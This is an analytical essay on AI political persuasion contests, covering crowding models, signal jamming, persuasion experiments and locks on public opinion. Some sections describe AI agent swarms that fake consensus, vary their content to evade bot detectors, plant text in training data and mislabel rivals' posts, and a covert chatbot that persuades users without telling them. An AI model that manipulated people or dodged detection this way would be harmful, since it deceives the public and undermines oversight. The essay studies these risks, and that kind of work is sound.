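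Online political adverts in 2020 seem at first to be a clear case of opposing campaigns cancelling out. For *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues recruited 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users and removed all political adverts from the feeds of a random subset for the six weeks before the presidential election. They found no detectable effect on turnout, political knowledge, polarisation or views of the candidates. They could rule out an effect on Donald Trump's favourability larger than 0.024 standard deviations.

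But most of these users mainly saw adverts favouring their own side. About 93% of the presidential adverts that Democrats saw on Facebook favoured the Democrats, and about 83% of those that Republicans saw favoured the Republicans. Few people saw enough opposing adverts to offset these, and the result was also null for each party's supporters separately. A simpler explanation is that the adverts had very little effect. Only 26% of them aimed to persuade, while 46% asked for money.

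Both campaigns may still have been right to buy the adverts. Allcott and colleagues could not rule out a return of up to 30 net votes for every $1,000 of additional spending by one party, and conclude that because the adverts were cheap, even very small effects could have made them worthwhile. A side can therefore have good reason to keep sending messages even when their effect on the public as a whole is too small to measure.

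### Experiments with AI persuaders on both sides

In the best-known trials of AI persuasion, each person talks to only one persuader. In a *Nature* study, researchers randomly assigned more than 2,000 Americans to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, chatbots moved people by about 10 points. Hackenburg and colleagues also gave each participant one persuader per conversation, and compared the results with those of a chat about a neutral topic.

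Such trials measure how far each side can move people on its own, but not what happens to someone who hears both. Subtracting one effect from the other is valid only if the second conversation has the same effect as it would have had without the first. Its effect could be larger if the second agent exposes a false claim by the first and wins the person over completely, or smaller if the person is tired of chatbots by then and ignores it. A trial that could settle the question would need one group that talks to neither agent, one for each agent alone, and one that talks to both, with the order varied.

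One-sided trials can still show whether two opposed agents are equally effective. In voice conversations described in *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), an AI argued to some people that things had gone "too far" and to others that they had not gone "far enough". Both versions shifted opinions compared with a control group, but the "not far enough" version had a particularly strong effect, even among people who initially disagreed. Two campaigns with equally capable agents and equal effort could therefore fail to cancel out, because one position may be easier to argue than the other. An AI that was not instructed to take either side also shifted opinions.

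Few experiments have yet exposed the same person to AI persuaders from both sides, and the largest ones measure whether people can identify true statements rather than which side they end up supporting. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half of whom accepted the scientific mainstream on Covid-19 and half of whom were sceptical of it. Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o argued for and against a factual claim over three rounds, and the participant could question either one. Participants' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 of these debates. It fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across another 448 sessions with a single AI adviser, which argued for the correct answer about half the time.

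Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) obtained a similar result in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, using a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and unfamiliar topics in science and technology. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate about them, and then chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single AI advocate produced no improvement. The rise to 50% is weak evidence that people learned the truth, because participants left completely unsure by the debate could have reached that level by guessing. Rahman and colleagues' participants started above 50% and moved further from it, so guessing can't explain their improvement.

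In both experiments, a model argued against a copy of itself, so the two sides were equally skilled. Their arguments still did not cancel out, and the side with the facts gained, as the optimists would expect. Voters choosing between two candidates often have no comparable fact to decide the question, so cancelling might be more common in elections than in these debates.

A smaller study, *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), directly measured the opinions of 83 people who discussed a topic with chatbots. Of those whose chatbots always disagreed with them, 59% changed their opinion, compared with 31% of those in a balanced condition. Balance seems to have roughly halved opinion change without eliminating it. But the 31% amounts to nine people, and because all three groups talked to chatbots, it is unclear how many would have changed their minds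 anyway.

Two AI agents that disagree in a chat may both be serving the same side. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes a Japanese experiment with 480 participants in which one AI encouraged an activity and another, Yuu, countered its latest remark. The experiment studied how to induce people to conform, so Yuu was part of a persuasion technique rather than an advocate for a rival. An advocacy group could stage a similar debate with an opponent that is meant to lose.

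### What a steady average can hide

If both sides deploy agents and average opinion does not move, many people may still have changed their minds in opposite directions. Among Rahman and colleagues' participants with mainstream views, accuracy rose by 6.9 percentage points after the debates, but participants switched their answers in 24.1% of sessions, from wrong to right in 15.5% and from right to wrong in 8.6%. Had those two shares been equal, average accuracy would not have changed, but the people who ended up wrong would still have been worse off. A lone adviser did more harm than the debates, leading mainstream participants from right to wrong in 22.9% of sessions.

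Exposure may also be uneven. If half of a town's voters hear only from A's agents and move four points towards A, while the other half hear only from B's and move four points towards B, the town's average stays the same. The two halves end up eight points further apart if each already favoured the side it heard from, but closer together if each favoured the other side. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a summary of the *Nature* study, notes that the chatbots were better at persuading a candidate's opponents than at mobilising existing supporters. The halves are therefore more likely to move closer together if campaigns contact each other's voters. If campaigns mostly contact their own, as they did with adverts in 2020, the harm may be small, since Allcott and colleagues detected no effect on polarisation.

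Timing can give one side an advantage even when the two sides' agents are equally persuasive. In the *Nature* study, roughly a third of the chatbots' effect remained after a month. Suppose A's agent moves a voter six points towards A a month before an election, and B's agent moves her six points towards B the day before. Only two points of A's effect would remain by election day, leaving her four points closer to B than she was originally. The effect of television adverts can fade much faster. Spenkuch and Toniatti cite a large randomised trial in Texas in which an advertising campaign's effect had almost disappeared within one to two weeks. Both sides therefore have a reason to save their messages for the last few days, when voters are already receiving the most.

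Total turnout can hide changes in the same way. Spenkuch and Toniatti found that the total amount of political advertising had almost no effect on how many people voted. But they also used official voting records to compare people living near each other on opposite sides of a media-market border, and found that an imbalance in adverts changed which party's supporters voted. This change in who voted can account for much of the effect on vote shares, and it may explain why campaigns advertise so heavily even though each advert influences opinions only briefly.

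## The case that the race harms everyone whoever wins

Even when two campaigns cancel each other out, their messages fill the feeds and inboxes that everyone else uses. People who expect the race to harm everyone argue that these messages hide genuine contributions. They also argue that rivalry makes beliefs less accurate by rewarding exaggeration, and that when crowds of participants are fake, the voices people hear are no longer independent.

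### Crowding

*Information congestion* (Anderson and de Palma, 2009) models crowding in junk mail, spam and telemarketing. A reader can't tell what a message offers until she opens it, so she opens messages at random. She stops when opening another would take more effort than the average message is worth. A sender sends a message only if the gain from reaching her, multiplied by the chance that she opens it, covers the cost of sending it.

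Suppose senders send n messages and she opens φ of them. If φ is less than n, each message has a chance of φ/n of reaching her. Let γ be the cost of sending, and let π(n) be what the least keen active sender gains if she opens its message. Senders keep joining in until

(φ/n) × π(n) = γ.

A reader opens messages until the effort of opening one more equals the average value of the messages in her inbox. The outcome has to satisfy both conditions.

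Suppose a hundred groups could each write once to a town councillor. The most eager group would gain $10 if she read its message, the next $9.90, and so on down to almost nothing. The more eager groups also have more useful things to tell her, so the value of a message to her falls in the same order, from $1 to almost nothing. Reading the first message takes effort she values at 2 cents, the second 4 cents, the third 6 cents, and so on.

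| Cost of sending | Messages she receives | Average value to her | Messages she reads | Her net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 40 | 80¢ | 40 | $16 |
| 75¢ | 80 | 60¢ | 30 | $9 |

When a message costs 75 cents to write, 80 groups write to the councillor and she reads 30 of the messages. The 80th group would gain $2 if she read its message, so its expected gain is 75 cents, just enough to cover the cost. The councillor now receives twice as many messages as before and reads a quarter fewer. Even the keenest group is worse off, because it used to pay $6 to gain $10, a net gain of $4, and now pays 75 cents for a three-in-eight chance of gaining $10, an expected net gain of $3.

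This happens because each group considers its own chance of reaching the recipient and ignores the attention it takes from the others. Anderson and de Palma call this "over-fishing" because attention is like a fishery that anyone may enter. They note that Americans left 46% of their bulk mail unopened.

The councillor reads fewer messages only because the less keen groups also have less to tell her. If every message were equally useful, she would read the same number however many arrived, and each would have a smaller chance of being read. If the less keen senders had the most useful things to say, making messages easier to send could even lead her to read more. AI might have this effect on public consultations. Schneier and Sanders point out that agencies easily dismiss general comments in favour of specific ones, and that most people have no time to learn the specifics. AI makes detailed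 comments easy to write. By one 2025 estimate, people had used AI to help write a fifth of public submissions to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

Senders with more at stake can still crowd out useful ones. Anderson and de Palma describe a "Gresham's law of junk mail", after the saying that bad money drives out good. Suppose one large class of senders gains a lot from each message but tells the reader little, while another gains less but tells her more. The first class keeps sending until another message would only break even. By then the second class would expect to lose money on a message, so it sends none. If the remaining messages aren't worth the effort of opening, the reader ignores them all. A resident who knows that a junction floods could lose the councillor's attention in this way to lobbyists with much more to gain.

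This model describes advertisers that each send one message and compete only for attention. An advocacy agent can send thousands of messages, and opposing political campaigns also try to undo each other's effects. Both differences probably make the crowding worse. Anderson and de Palma suggest that firms selling competing products compete excessively for both the reader's attention and one another's customers.

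In the simple contest model, two evenly matched sides sent 500,000 messages between them when each message cost $1, and 50 million when each cost one cent. Suppose that ordinary people write 1 million posts in the same space. Genuine posts would make up 67% of the total at $1 per message and about 2% at one cent. A person who reads 50 posts would see about 33 genuine ones at the higher price and about one at the lower.

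Which side wins makes little difference to the harm. If one side's messages cost half a cent each and the other's cost one cent, the first side wins two-thirds of the time, but together they send about 67 million messages, and only 1.5% of posts are genuine. These figures assume that readers sample posts at random and that nobody filters anything. Real feeds rank posts and platforms delete many, so the low share of genuine posts shows how much a filter would have to remove, rather than what a reader would see.

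Crowding also reduces accuracy when readers can't tell fake posts from genuine ones. In *Troll Farms* (Denter and Ginzburg, 2024), a voter receives one message, which may report something real or come from a troll farm. The more likely the message is to be fake, the less it should change her mind. The model has only one troll farm, but adding a second is easy.

Suppose a mayor has a 50% chance of being competent, and genuine posts about his competence are right 80% of the time. If a voter reads one post and believes it, she will be right 80% of the time. If his supporters then add one fake favourable post for every genuine one, she will be right only 65% of the time, and most of her mistakes will favour the mayor. If his opponents respond with as many fake hostile posts, her mistakes will no longer favour either side, but she will be right only 60% of the time.

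Denter and Ginzburg also found that a troll farm is more effective when genuine information is good, because voters then take every message more seriously. Voters who give new information less weight than they should are harder to manipulate.

### Why an honest side exaggerates

Economists use the term signal jamming for attempts to distort information when the audience knows that someone has a reason to distort it. Suppose an official asks a trade association what a new rule will cost. She knows that such associations usually add $20 million, so she subtracts that much. If the true cost is $50 million, the association says $70 million and she arrives at the right figure. If it said $50 million, she would conclude that the cost was $30 million, so it has to exaggerate for her to get the right answer. A consumer group that people expect to understate the cost has to understate it for the same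 reason.

Neither group fools the official, but either would lose out by being the only honest one. *Manipulated Voters in Competitive Election Campaigns* (Aköz and Arbatlı, 2013) obtains a similar result for two candidates. Each voter sees a noisy signal of which candidate is closer to their views, and each candidate can pay to shift that signal in their own favour. If the two candidates are equally good at this, their efforts cancel out. Otherwise voters know which candidate is manipulating them more but underestimate by how much, so their beliefs shift towards that candidate.

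Exaggeration by evenly matched sides may waste effort without making the public's beliefs less accurate, as long as people know how much to discount, but often they don't. If some trade associations overstate a figure by $10 million and others by $30 million, an official who always subtracts $20 million is right on average but off by $10 million each time. Readers have some idea how a trade association behaves, but they have no track record by which to judge an account that appeared last week.

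*Creating Confusion* (Edmond and Lu, 2018) models a politician who wants to stop people from making informed decisions. The public understands his motives and allows for them, so its beliefs remain right on average but become noisier. Edmond and Lu apply the model to social media, which they argue gives people better information but also makes manipulation easier. If manipulation becomes easy enough, people end up worse off despite the better information. If it becomes only moderately easier and people coordinate well, manipulation backfires, and the politician would rather commit to not manipulating at all. The model has only one politician, so it doesn't show whether a rival would add to the noise or reduce it.

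Some people don't discount at all. Grunewald, Klümper and Kräkel (2024) model an election in which both candidates manipulate information and some voters naively ignore this. The electorate then chooses worse candidates, and political attitudes move further apart. In the trade association example, a naive reader would believe the cost was $70 million and a wary one would believe it was $50 million after reading the same report.

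Outright falsehood can escalate in a similar way. Amini, Bayiz and colleagues (2025), in *How media competition fuels the spread of misinformation*, modelled two opposed players, each in charge of a group of news sources with similar politics. In every news cycle, each source publishes either a factual story or a misleading one. A misleading story attracts more attention immediately but costs the source some credibility. If cₜ is a source's credibility and aₜ is 1 for a factual story and 0 for a misleading one, then

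cₜ₊₁ = λcₜ + (1 − λ)aₜ,

where λ, between 0 and 1, measures how long the public remembers. If λ is 0.9, a fully trusted source falls from 1 to 0.9 after one misleading story and to about 0.35 after ten in a row. Sceptical people then pay less attention to it, but the most susceptible don't care.

When one player spreads more misinformation, the other's best response is to spread more too. In simulations in the paper's 2024 preprint, when the left-hand player avoided misinformation, the right-hand player pulled the public towards its own extreme. The model is a zero-sum game, in which whatever one player loses the other gains, so escalation can't literally be the lose-lose situation for the players that Amini and colleagues describe. The simulated public loses on both sides because it sees more false stories.

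The escalation depends on the assumption that misleading stories attract extra attention. It can also reverse, because a biased but highly credible source pushes its rivals towards factual reporting. Making the public more sceptical helps up to a point, but beyond that, exposure to misinformation suddenly increases in the preprint's simulations. The players start building up the credibility of their most partisan sources to win over sceptical people, and spread misinformation more often through centrist sources instead.

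Anonymous advocacy accounts have much less reputation to lose than news outlets or official campaigns. In the model, every source starts out fully trusted, and the most partisan sources use that trust to win followers before their credibility runs out. A side that could keep opening new accounts might repeat this indefinitely, though real readers are unlikely to trust a new account completely.

### Fake crowds on both sides

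In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (*Science*, 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues worry more about who seems to be speaking than about what is said. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content, adapt to responses as they arrive, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. The varied tone and content make swarms hard to catch, because detectors generally look for accounts that behave suspiciously alike.

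A swarm can build a synthetic consensus by introducing the same view into many separate communities and liking its own posts. Schroeder and colleagues argue that people then adjust their opinions more to what their peers seem to think than to the evidence. People may also pass the view on, which gives the synthetic consensus some real supporters.

Collective judgement suffers when many posts depend on one source. Suppose 100 residents guess what a bridge will cost. Each is typically wrong by $10 million, but their mistakes are unrelated, so the high guesses offset the low ones and the average is typically wrong by only $1 million. If a single operator runs all 100 accounts and bases every post on the same guess, the average is as unreliable as that one guess, but a reader who thinks she has heard from 100 people will trust it far too much.

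Two opposed swarms of equal size can cancel each other's false majorities, but they also make public opinion look more evenly split than it is. Suppose 100 real people discuss a cycle lane and 90 of them support it. Opponents add 500 fake accounts, and apparent support falls to 15%. Supporters respond with 500 fake accounts, and it rises to 54%. Supporters appear to be the majority again, but a plan that nearly everyone liked now looks closely contested. This distortion helps whichever side has fewer real supporters.

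The swarms can also reduce trust where it is warranted. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some operators may welcome exposure, because news of manipulation also spreads confusion. People may mistake genuine users for bots or deliberately accuse them of being bots. Two rival sides would each have a reason to accuse the other's real supporters, and bystanders would have trouble telling which accusations were true.

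Schroeder and colleagues argue that well-meaning swarms couldn't simply counter malicious ones, because social media often rewards outrage and fear over civil messages, and because well-meaning groups won't use deception or impersonation. A scrupulous side might therefore lose. If neither side has scruples, the two may be evenly matched, but their fake crowds will keep growing.

Some of the harm may outlast the argument, because fabricated posts can enter the text that developers use to train language models. Schroeder and colleagues think that some pro-Kremlin websites exist mainly for this purpose. These sites copy articles across hundreds of domains, are awkward to use and attract few human visitors. If two rival campaigns both did this, later AI systems would learn from more fabricated text from each side.

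Schroeder and colleagues say these harms are possible but depend on how platforms and governments behave. Past evidence gives some reason to doubt that the harms will occur. When Russia's Internet Research Agency ran fake accounts on Twitter in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues use the case to illustrate the limits of human-run operations, which AI can help overcome, but it is also consistent with the view that such campaigns achieve little whoever runs them.

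### Races in many institutions at once

Schneier and Sanders argue that the same pattern is appearing in many institutions besides social media. If they are right, it is harder for people to avoid the harm by looking elsewhere for reliable information. Academic journals receive large numbers of AI-generated papers and use AI to help review them. Brazil's courts adopted AI to sort cases and then faced a growing number of cases filed with the help of AI. Bots overwhelm the developers of open-source software with proposed code. Staff in the US Congress use AI to handle emails from constituents, some of whom use AI to write them.

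Schneier and Sanders call this arms race inevitable, because everyone in an adversarial system has a reason to use AI and, without new rules, is free to do so. They think any advantage is likely to be temporary, but the harm is real. Science suffers if sloppy AI papers crowd out legitimate research, and citizens lose out if officials use AI to dismiss them. Schneier and Sanders also find some cases heartening, because people who face AI can use it too.

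Most of these races are between people who submit material and people who have to read it, not between rival advocates. An author and a journal's editor both want good papers to be published, even if the author cares most about her own, but two political campaigns have no such common interest. So the examples are good evidence that easily produced text puts pressure on institutions, but weaker evidence about what opposing advocates do to each other.

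*The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI* (Zhang and Zhang, 2025) offers a general explanation of why cheap text lowers quality. It assumes that AI can replace human labour in making poor content but only assist it in making good content. Suppose a carefully checked report costs $990 in human work and $10 in AI, while a page of plausible filler costs $1 in AI and needs no human work. If the price of AI halves, the report becomes 0.5% cheaper and the filler 50% cheaper, so producers have more reason to make filler.

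Zhang and Zhang call the outcome a "polluted information equilibrium". Three failures keep it in place:

- Producers of poor content don't pay for the harm it does to readers and to public trust.
- The platform may profit from promoting poor content and from moderating too little of it, because it earns money from engagement.
- People check too few claims, because each person bears the whole cost of checking while others share the benefit.

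In this model, cheaper AI leads to more poor content, gives it a larger share of people's attention and leaves society worse off. Advocacy agents could cause the same failures, but the model has only one platform with its producers and readers, and no opposing political sides. The assumption about good content is also questionable. If AI can find and check evidence without much human work, careful reports become cheaper too, and the result may not hold.

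### Whether better filters would be enough

An obvious reply is that AI can read messages as well as write them, and cheap sending need not cause crowding if reading also takes less effort. Suppose an AI assistant cut the councillor's effort per message by 90% while sending still cost 75 cents. About 92 groups would write to her, she would get through all their messages, and her net benefit would rise to about $41, compared with $16 when sending was expensive.

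But that example has only 100 groups, each writing once. When volume decides who wins, the number of messages can grow without that limit. A filter would have to remove 99% of the 50 million automated posts, and no genuine ones, for 67% of posts to be genuine again. If it removed 90%, only 17% of the remaining posts would be genuine.

Anderson and de Palma considered a reader who throws away some of her mail based on the envelope and puts the rest in a "maybe" pile. The crowding then occurs in that pile, and their main results still hold. An AI system that writes a different, relevant-looking message to each reader would get many more messages into the pile.

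Stricter defences may encourage manipulation. *Information manipulation and competition* (Grunewald and Kräkel, 2022) shows that more rigorous institutions against manipulation can increase it in equilibrium. One possible reason is that people trust whatever passes a strict check, which makes passing it more valuable. Rival campaigns might also use filters against each other. Schroeder and colleagues propose tools that label posts likely to come from swarms, but warn that a swarm could approve its own propaganda and falsely report its opponents' posts.

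### Whether people can retreat to trusted sources

Readers can also stop reading a site that gives them too little truth. *The Game Theory of Fake News* (2021) models repeated dealings between a news site and a reader who can always guarantee herself a payoff of zero by leaving. A site that wants to spread falsehoods therefore has to publish enough true stories to keep her, while a mainstream site whose readers value the truth has no need to publish false ones. Competition for such readers could protect accuracy even if advocacy agents fill other parts of the internet.

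Platforms earn money from engagement, so they have a reason to prevent a mass departure of users. Schroeder and colleagues therefore expect them to intervene, though probably to keep manipulation at a tolerable level rather than eliminate it. The researchers also see signs that people are moving to smaller communities and relying more on verified outlets, which could limit the harm.

Retreat helps readers more than it helps people who want to be heard. Schroeder and colleagues warn that if feeds and readers rely on follower counts, verification badges and existing fame to decide whom to trust, attention will concentrate on celebrities, politicians and large brands. A resident with no followers who accurately reports a flooded junction would then be harder to find, even if most of what people read was true. An agency that has asked the public for comments can't retreat in the same way, because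 it may most need to hear from people it doesn't already know.

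## The case that one side gains a lasting advantage

Rival campaigns are rarely equal. One may have a better AI model, more money, a friendly platform or government, or fewer scruples about lying. If such differences decide the outcome, the public should worry more about who wins the race than about what it costs. In the simple contest model, a side that paid half as much per message as its rival won two-thirds of the time. But an advantage lasts only if the rival can't copy it or undo its effects.

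### A side with AI against a side without it

Hackenburg and colleagues compared how persuasive AI and humans were in four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement, from 0 to 100, with one of ten positions on UK policy. They then chatted with an AI or a human who argued for that position, without being told which, and rated their agreement again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

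| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy positions themselves, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. None of the 275 people who acted as persuaders in the first two experiments did better than the AI's average.

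After eight hours of coaching, the debaters were still 4.1 points behind the AI. In two sessions, 43 of them practised against it, saw which of their own conversations had changed minds, and read what the AI would have written in their place. They improved by about one point, too little to distinguish from chance.

The AI lost its persuasive lead over humans only when it was held to human speed and message length. Those limits also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the human and AI groups, those that made more claims were more persuasive, so the AI's advantage seems to come mainly from how much information it can supply in a short time.

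A side without AI therefore can't expect to close the gap by training its volunteers. The AI moved people about 2.7 times as far as ordinary people did, so volunteers would need about 2,700 conversations to match 1,000 by the AI. At 14 minutes each, those conversations would take about 640 hours. The AI's advantage in each exchange may be smaller in political texts, which are usually short, but even the slowed AI argued as well as a coached debater.

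The AI was also better at raising money. In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control group, while canvassers from a firm that had previously raised money for the charity raised it by 7 pence.

Most of this influence faded. Five to ten months after the first three experiments, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. This left the AI with a lead of only 1.5 points. In the donation experiment, neither effect was detectable after about four and a half months. A campaign would therefore have to keep talking to people to keep its lead.

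No second persuader argued back in any of these conversations. If both sides had AI, each would have the same advantage over humans, and the outcome would depend on differences between their agents.

### Whether a better model is enough

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared leading models from four companies. Their second experiment, in November 2025, had 6,157 participants. Each chatbot argued against the participant's existing view on either a $15 minimum wage or lower college fees for illegal immigrants. Compared with a placebo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the share of people who took its side by 18.7 percentage points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8.

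A campaign using Grok 4 would have needed about 1.6 times as many conversations as one using Claude to win over the same number of people. But the choice of position seemed to matter more than the choice of model. Grok 4, the weakest model, moved people by 16.9 points when it argued for these policies, while Claude, the strongest, moved them by only 11.8 when it argued against them. The comparison isn't exact, because a policy's supporters may be easier or harder to persuade than its opponents.

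The campaign's instructions also affected how persuasive a chatbot was. Chen and colleagues told some chatbots only to persuade and others to rely on facts and evidence. The second instruction raised Claude's persuasive effect from 17.4 points to 20.3 but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. When each model had the instruction that worked better for it, the two were about equally persuasive.

A campaign also does not need the largest model. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people and estimated that using ten times as much computing power in training would make a model only 1.6 percentage points more persuasive. There was a 3.5-point difference between two versions of GPT-4o that were about the same size but had different later training.

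Researchers trained a second model to predict how much each of a chatbot's possible replies would change a person's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the largest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A poorly funded group could run a model of that size on a laptop.

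Training data may be harder to get than the models themselves. The predictor was trained on 56,283 conversations in which researchers had recorded how people's opinions changed. The UK AI Security Institute keeps most of the transcripts from the later experiments private, partly because transcripts labelled with their effects could be used to train persuasive models. A campaign vendor with a large collection of such records might keep an advantage even after everyone had access to the same models. But it would need to measure opinions before and after each conversation, and a log of texts doesn't include those measurements.

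One side may have an advantage even when both use the same model. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that models argued more persuasively for positions they already favoured. A language model judged the debates, so the result may not hold for human audiences. Hackenburg and colleagues add that if both sides use the best systems, power could pass to the companies that supply them, because those companies can decide which positions their models will argue for. Chen and colleagues saw almost no sign of this on the two issues they studied, though they noted one conversation in their second experiment in which Claude declined to persuade and discussed both sides instead.

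A side with a weaker agent can also attack its rival's credibility. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, found that models are less persuasive to people who think the models are politically biased. Most people in their control group did not yet have strong opinions about whether AI models were biased, so campaigns could still do much to shape those opinions.

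### Money, platforms, governments and lies

A side with more money can reach more people, and reach may matter more than skill. Hackenburg and colleagues note that digital messages differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are. A rich campaign with an average agent could therefore beat a poor one with an excellent agent. But cheap AI may narrow the gap, since a small charity that could never afford professional canvassers can now run an agent. Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, expect AI to help less capable organisations especially, by making it easier to produce content and monitor people. They doubt that it will make lasting changes in public opinion much easier.

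A platform's owner can influence people by choosing what they see, without arguing with anyone. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned US users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on policy and current events. They were also 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.

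Turning the algorithm off for people who already used it had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and that they kept following them after leaving the algorithmic feed. This advantage outlasted its original cause, while the effects of AI conversations mostly did not. The experiment doesn't show that anyone designed the feed for this purpose. Earlier research found that the algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016, under different owners.

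Owning a chatbot seems to offer less influence, at least if the owner wants to hide the persuasion. In the field experiment in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, the covert chatbot brought up basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw it mentioned. On a hypothetical ballot, the chatbot would have shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point. Its users also rated it as more biased and were less willing to keep using it. A company whose chatbot argued harder would risk losing more customers, and outsiders could detect the persuasion by regularly sending the chatbot the same questions and comparing the answers.

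Governments have less reason than companies to worry about losing customers. Nyhan and colleagues warn that a state controlling AI development could build its preferred account of events into the models. The tools an opposition group relies on could then favour the government.

A side that is willing to lie may also have an advantage if audiences don't notice or punish the lies. A campaign may also spread falsehoods unintentionally. The Spokesman-Review reported that chatbots arguing for right-leaning politicians in one study made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones.

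### When a leader can lock in public support

In *Polarization by Design*, Kunievsky (2025) models what political elites would do if they could pay to change public opinion. Two elites, A and B, take turns in power. The one in power chooses between two policies but needs the support of at least half the public.

Suppose policy 1 raises public spending and policy 0 cuts it. A recession occurs in each period with probability π. Elite A wants to raise spending in a recession and cut it otherwise, while elite B wants the opposite. The two always disagree, but neither knows which policy it will want in the next period. An elite gains H whenever the policy it wants takes effect.

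Let p be the share of the public that supports policy 1. The ruling elite can shift p by any amount x at a cost of c(x), which rises more and more steeply because a few people are easier to convert than a whole society. Kunievsky uses c(x) = kx² in his simulations. Better persuasion technology lowers k.

With only one elite, public opinion never moves further from an even split, and the elite often pushes it closer. A divided public is useful because the elite can easily win a majority for whichever policy it wants next. It is less useful when the elite has a rival, because the rival can win over a divided public just as easily.

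Take a game with two periods, in which A rules first and B second. If most people already support what B wants, B does nothing. Otherwise, B needs to bring support only to exactly one half, since the ruling elite decides when the public is evenly split. B will pay for this only if it costs less than H. The largest shift worth paying for, Δ, is therefore given by

kΔ² = H, so Δ = √(H/k).

If A pushes support up to ½ + Δ or down to ½ − Δ, B finds the shift too expensive to reverse. Kunievsky calls these positions "semi-locks". They protect a policy rather than an elite. For example, if A locks in support for higher spending and the recession then ends, B will want higher spending and get it without paying to shift public support.

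A has four options: leave support alone, move it to one half, or move it to either lock. Suppose there is a recession, so A wants policy 1, and support starts at p₀, between one half and the upper lock. Moving to that lock is worth

H − k(½ + Δ − p₀)² + βπH

to A. The first term is the value of getting its policy now, and the second is the cost of persuasion. The third is the value of keeping the policy next period, multiplied by the chance that A will still want it and by β, a discount for having to wait. If A leaves support where it is, it gets H now and nothing later, because B can afford to reverse the majority.

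The table takes H = 1, β = 0.9, π = ½ and initial support of 55%.

| Cost of persuasion, k | Δ | Support at which the lock begins | A's cost of reaching it | A's payoff from the lock | A's payoff from doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 60% | 0.25 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 82% | 0.71 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Below 4 | Above 0.50 | No lock exists | – | – | 1.00 |

When persuasion is expensive, A builds a majority too large for B to profitably reverse. When the cost of persuasion, k, falls to 10, each percentage point of support costs less, but A would have to win so many more people that building this majority is no longer worthwhile. When k is below 4, even unanimous support offers no protection, because B can reduce it to one half for less than the policy is worth.

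Kunievsky also computed the elites' strategies over 600 periods. When persuasion takes few resources, public opinion converges on an even split. An elite that disagrees with the majority moves support to one half and stops, because going further would take more resources and the next ruler could easily undo it. With the public evenly split, that ruler can choose its own policy without persuading anyone, so it has no reason to move opinion either.

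Large majorities survive when persuasion is too expensive for anyone to change them. If the cost parameter k is 100 and 70% of people favour a policy, reducing support to 50% would cost 4, which is four times what the policy is worth for one period. At intermediate costs, an elite that agrees with the majority often strengthens it, while one that disagrees tends to push the public towards an even split.

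Cheap AI persuasion makes a lasting advantage harder to achieve when the two sides are equally capable. Each elite gets its way while in power, but it can't bind its successor. This result depends on Kunievsky's assumption that persuasion costs both sides the same.

Suppose instead that A has much better technology, with k = 1, while B still has k = 100. Starting from an even split, A can raise support to 60% at a cost of 0.01. B would have to spend 1, the policy's full value, to reverse it. B can't lock in a majority of its own, because A could reverse even unanimous support for B's position at a cost of 0.25. Lower persuasion costs therefore weaken locks when both sides have them, but strengthen one side's position when only that side has them.

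### How well the model fits a contest between AI agents

In the model, opinion stays where the last ruler left it, but in the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, only about 14% of the AI's effect remained after five to ten months. If A raised support for the policy from 50% to 60% and 14% of that gain remained when B took over, support would be 51.4%. With k at 100, B could reverse that majority at a cost of about 0.02. To maintain its lock, A would have to keep persuading people or use something more durable than a conversation, such as control over which accounts people follow.

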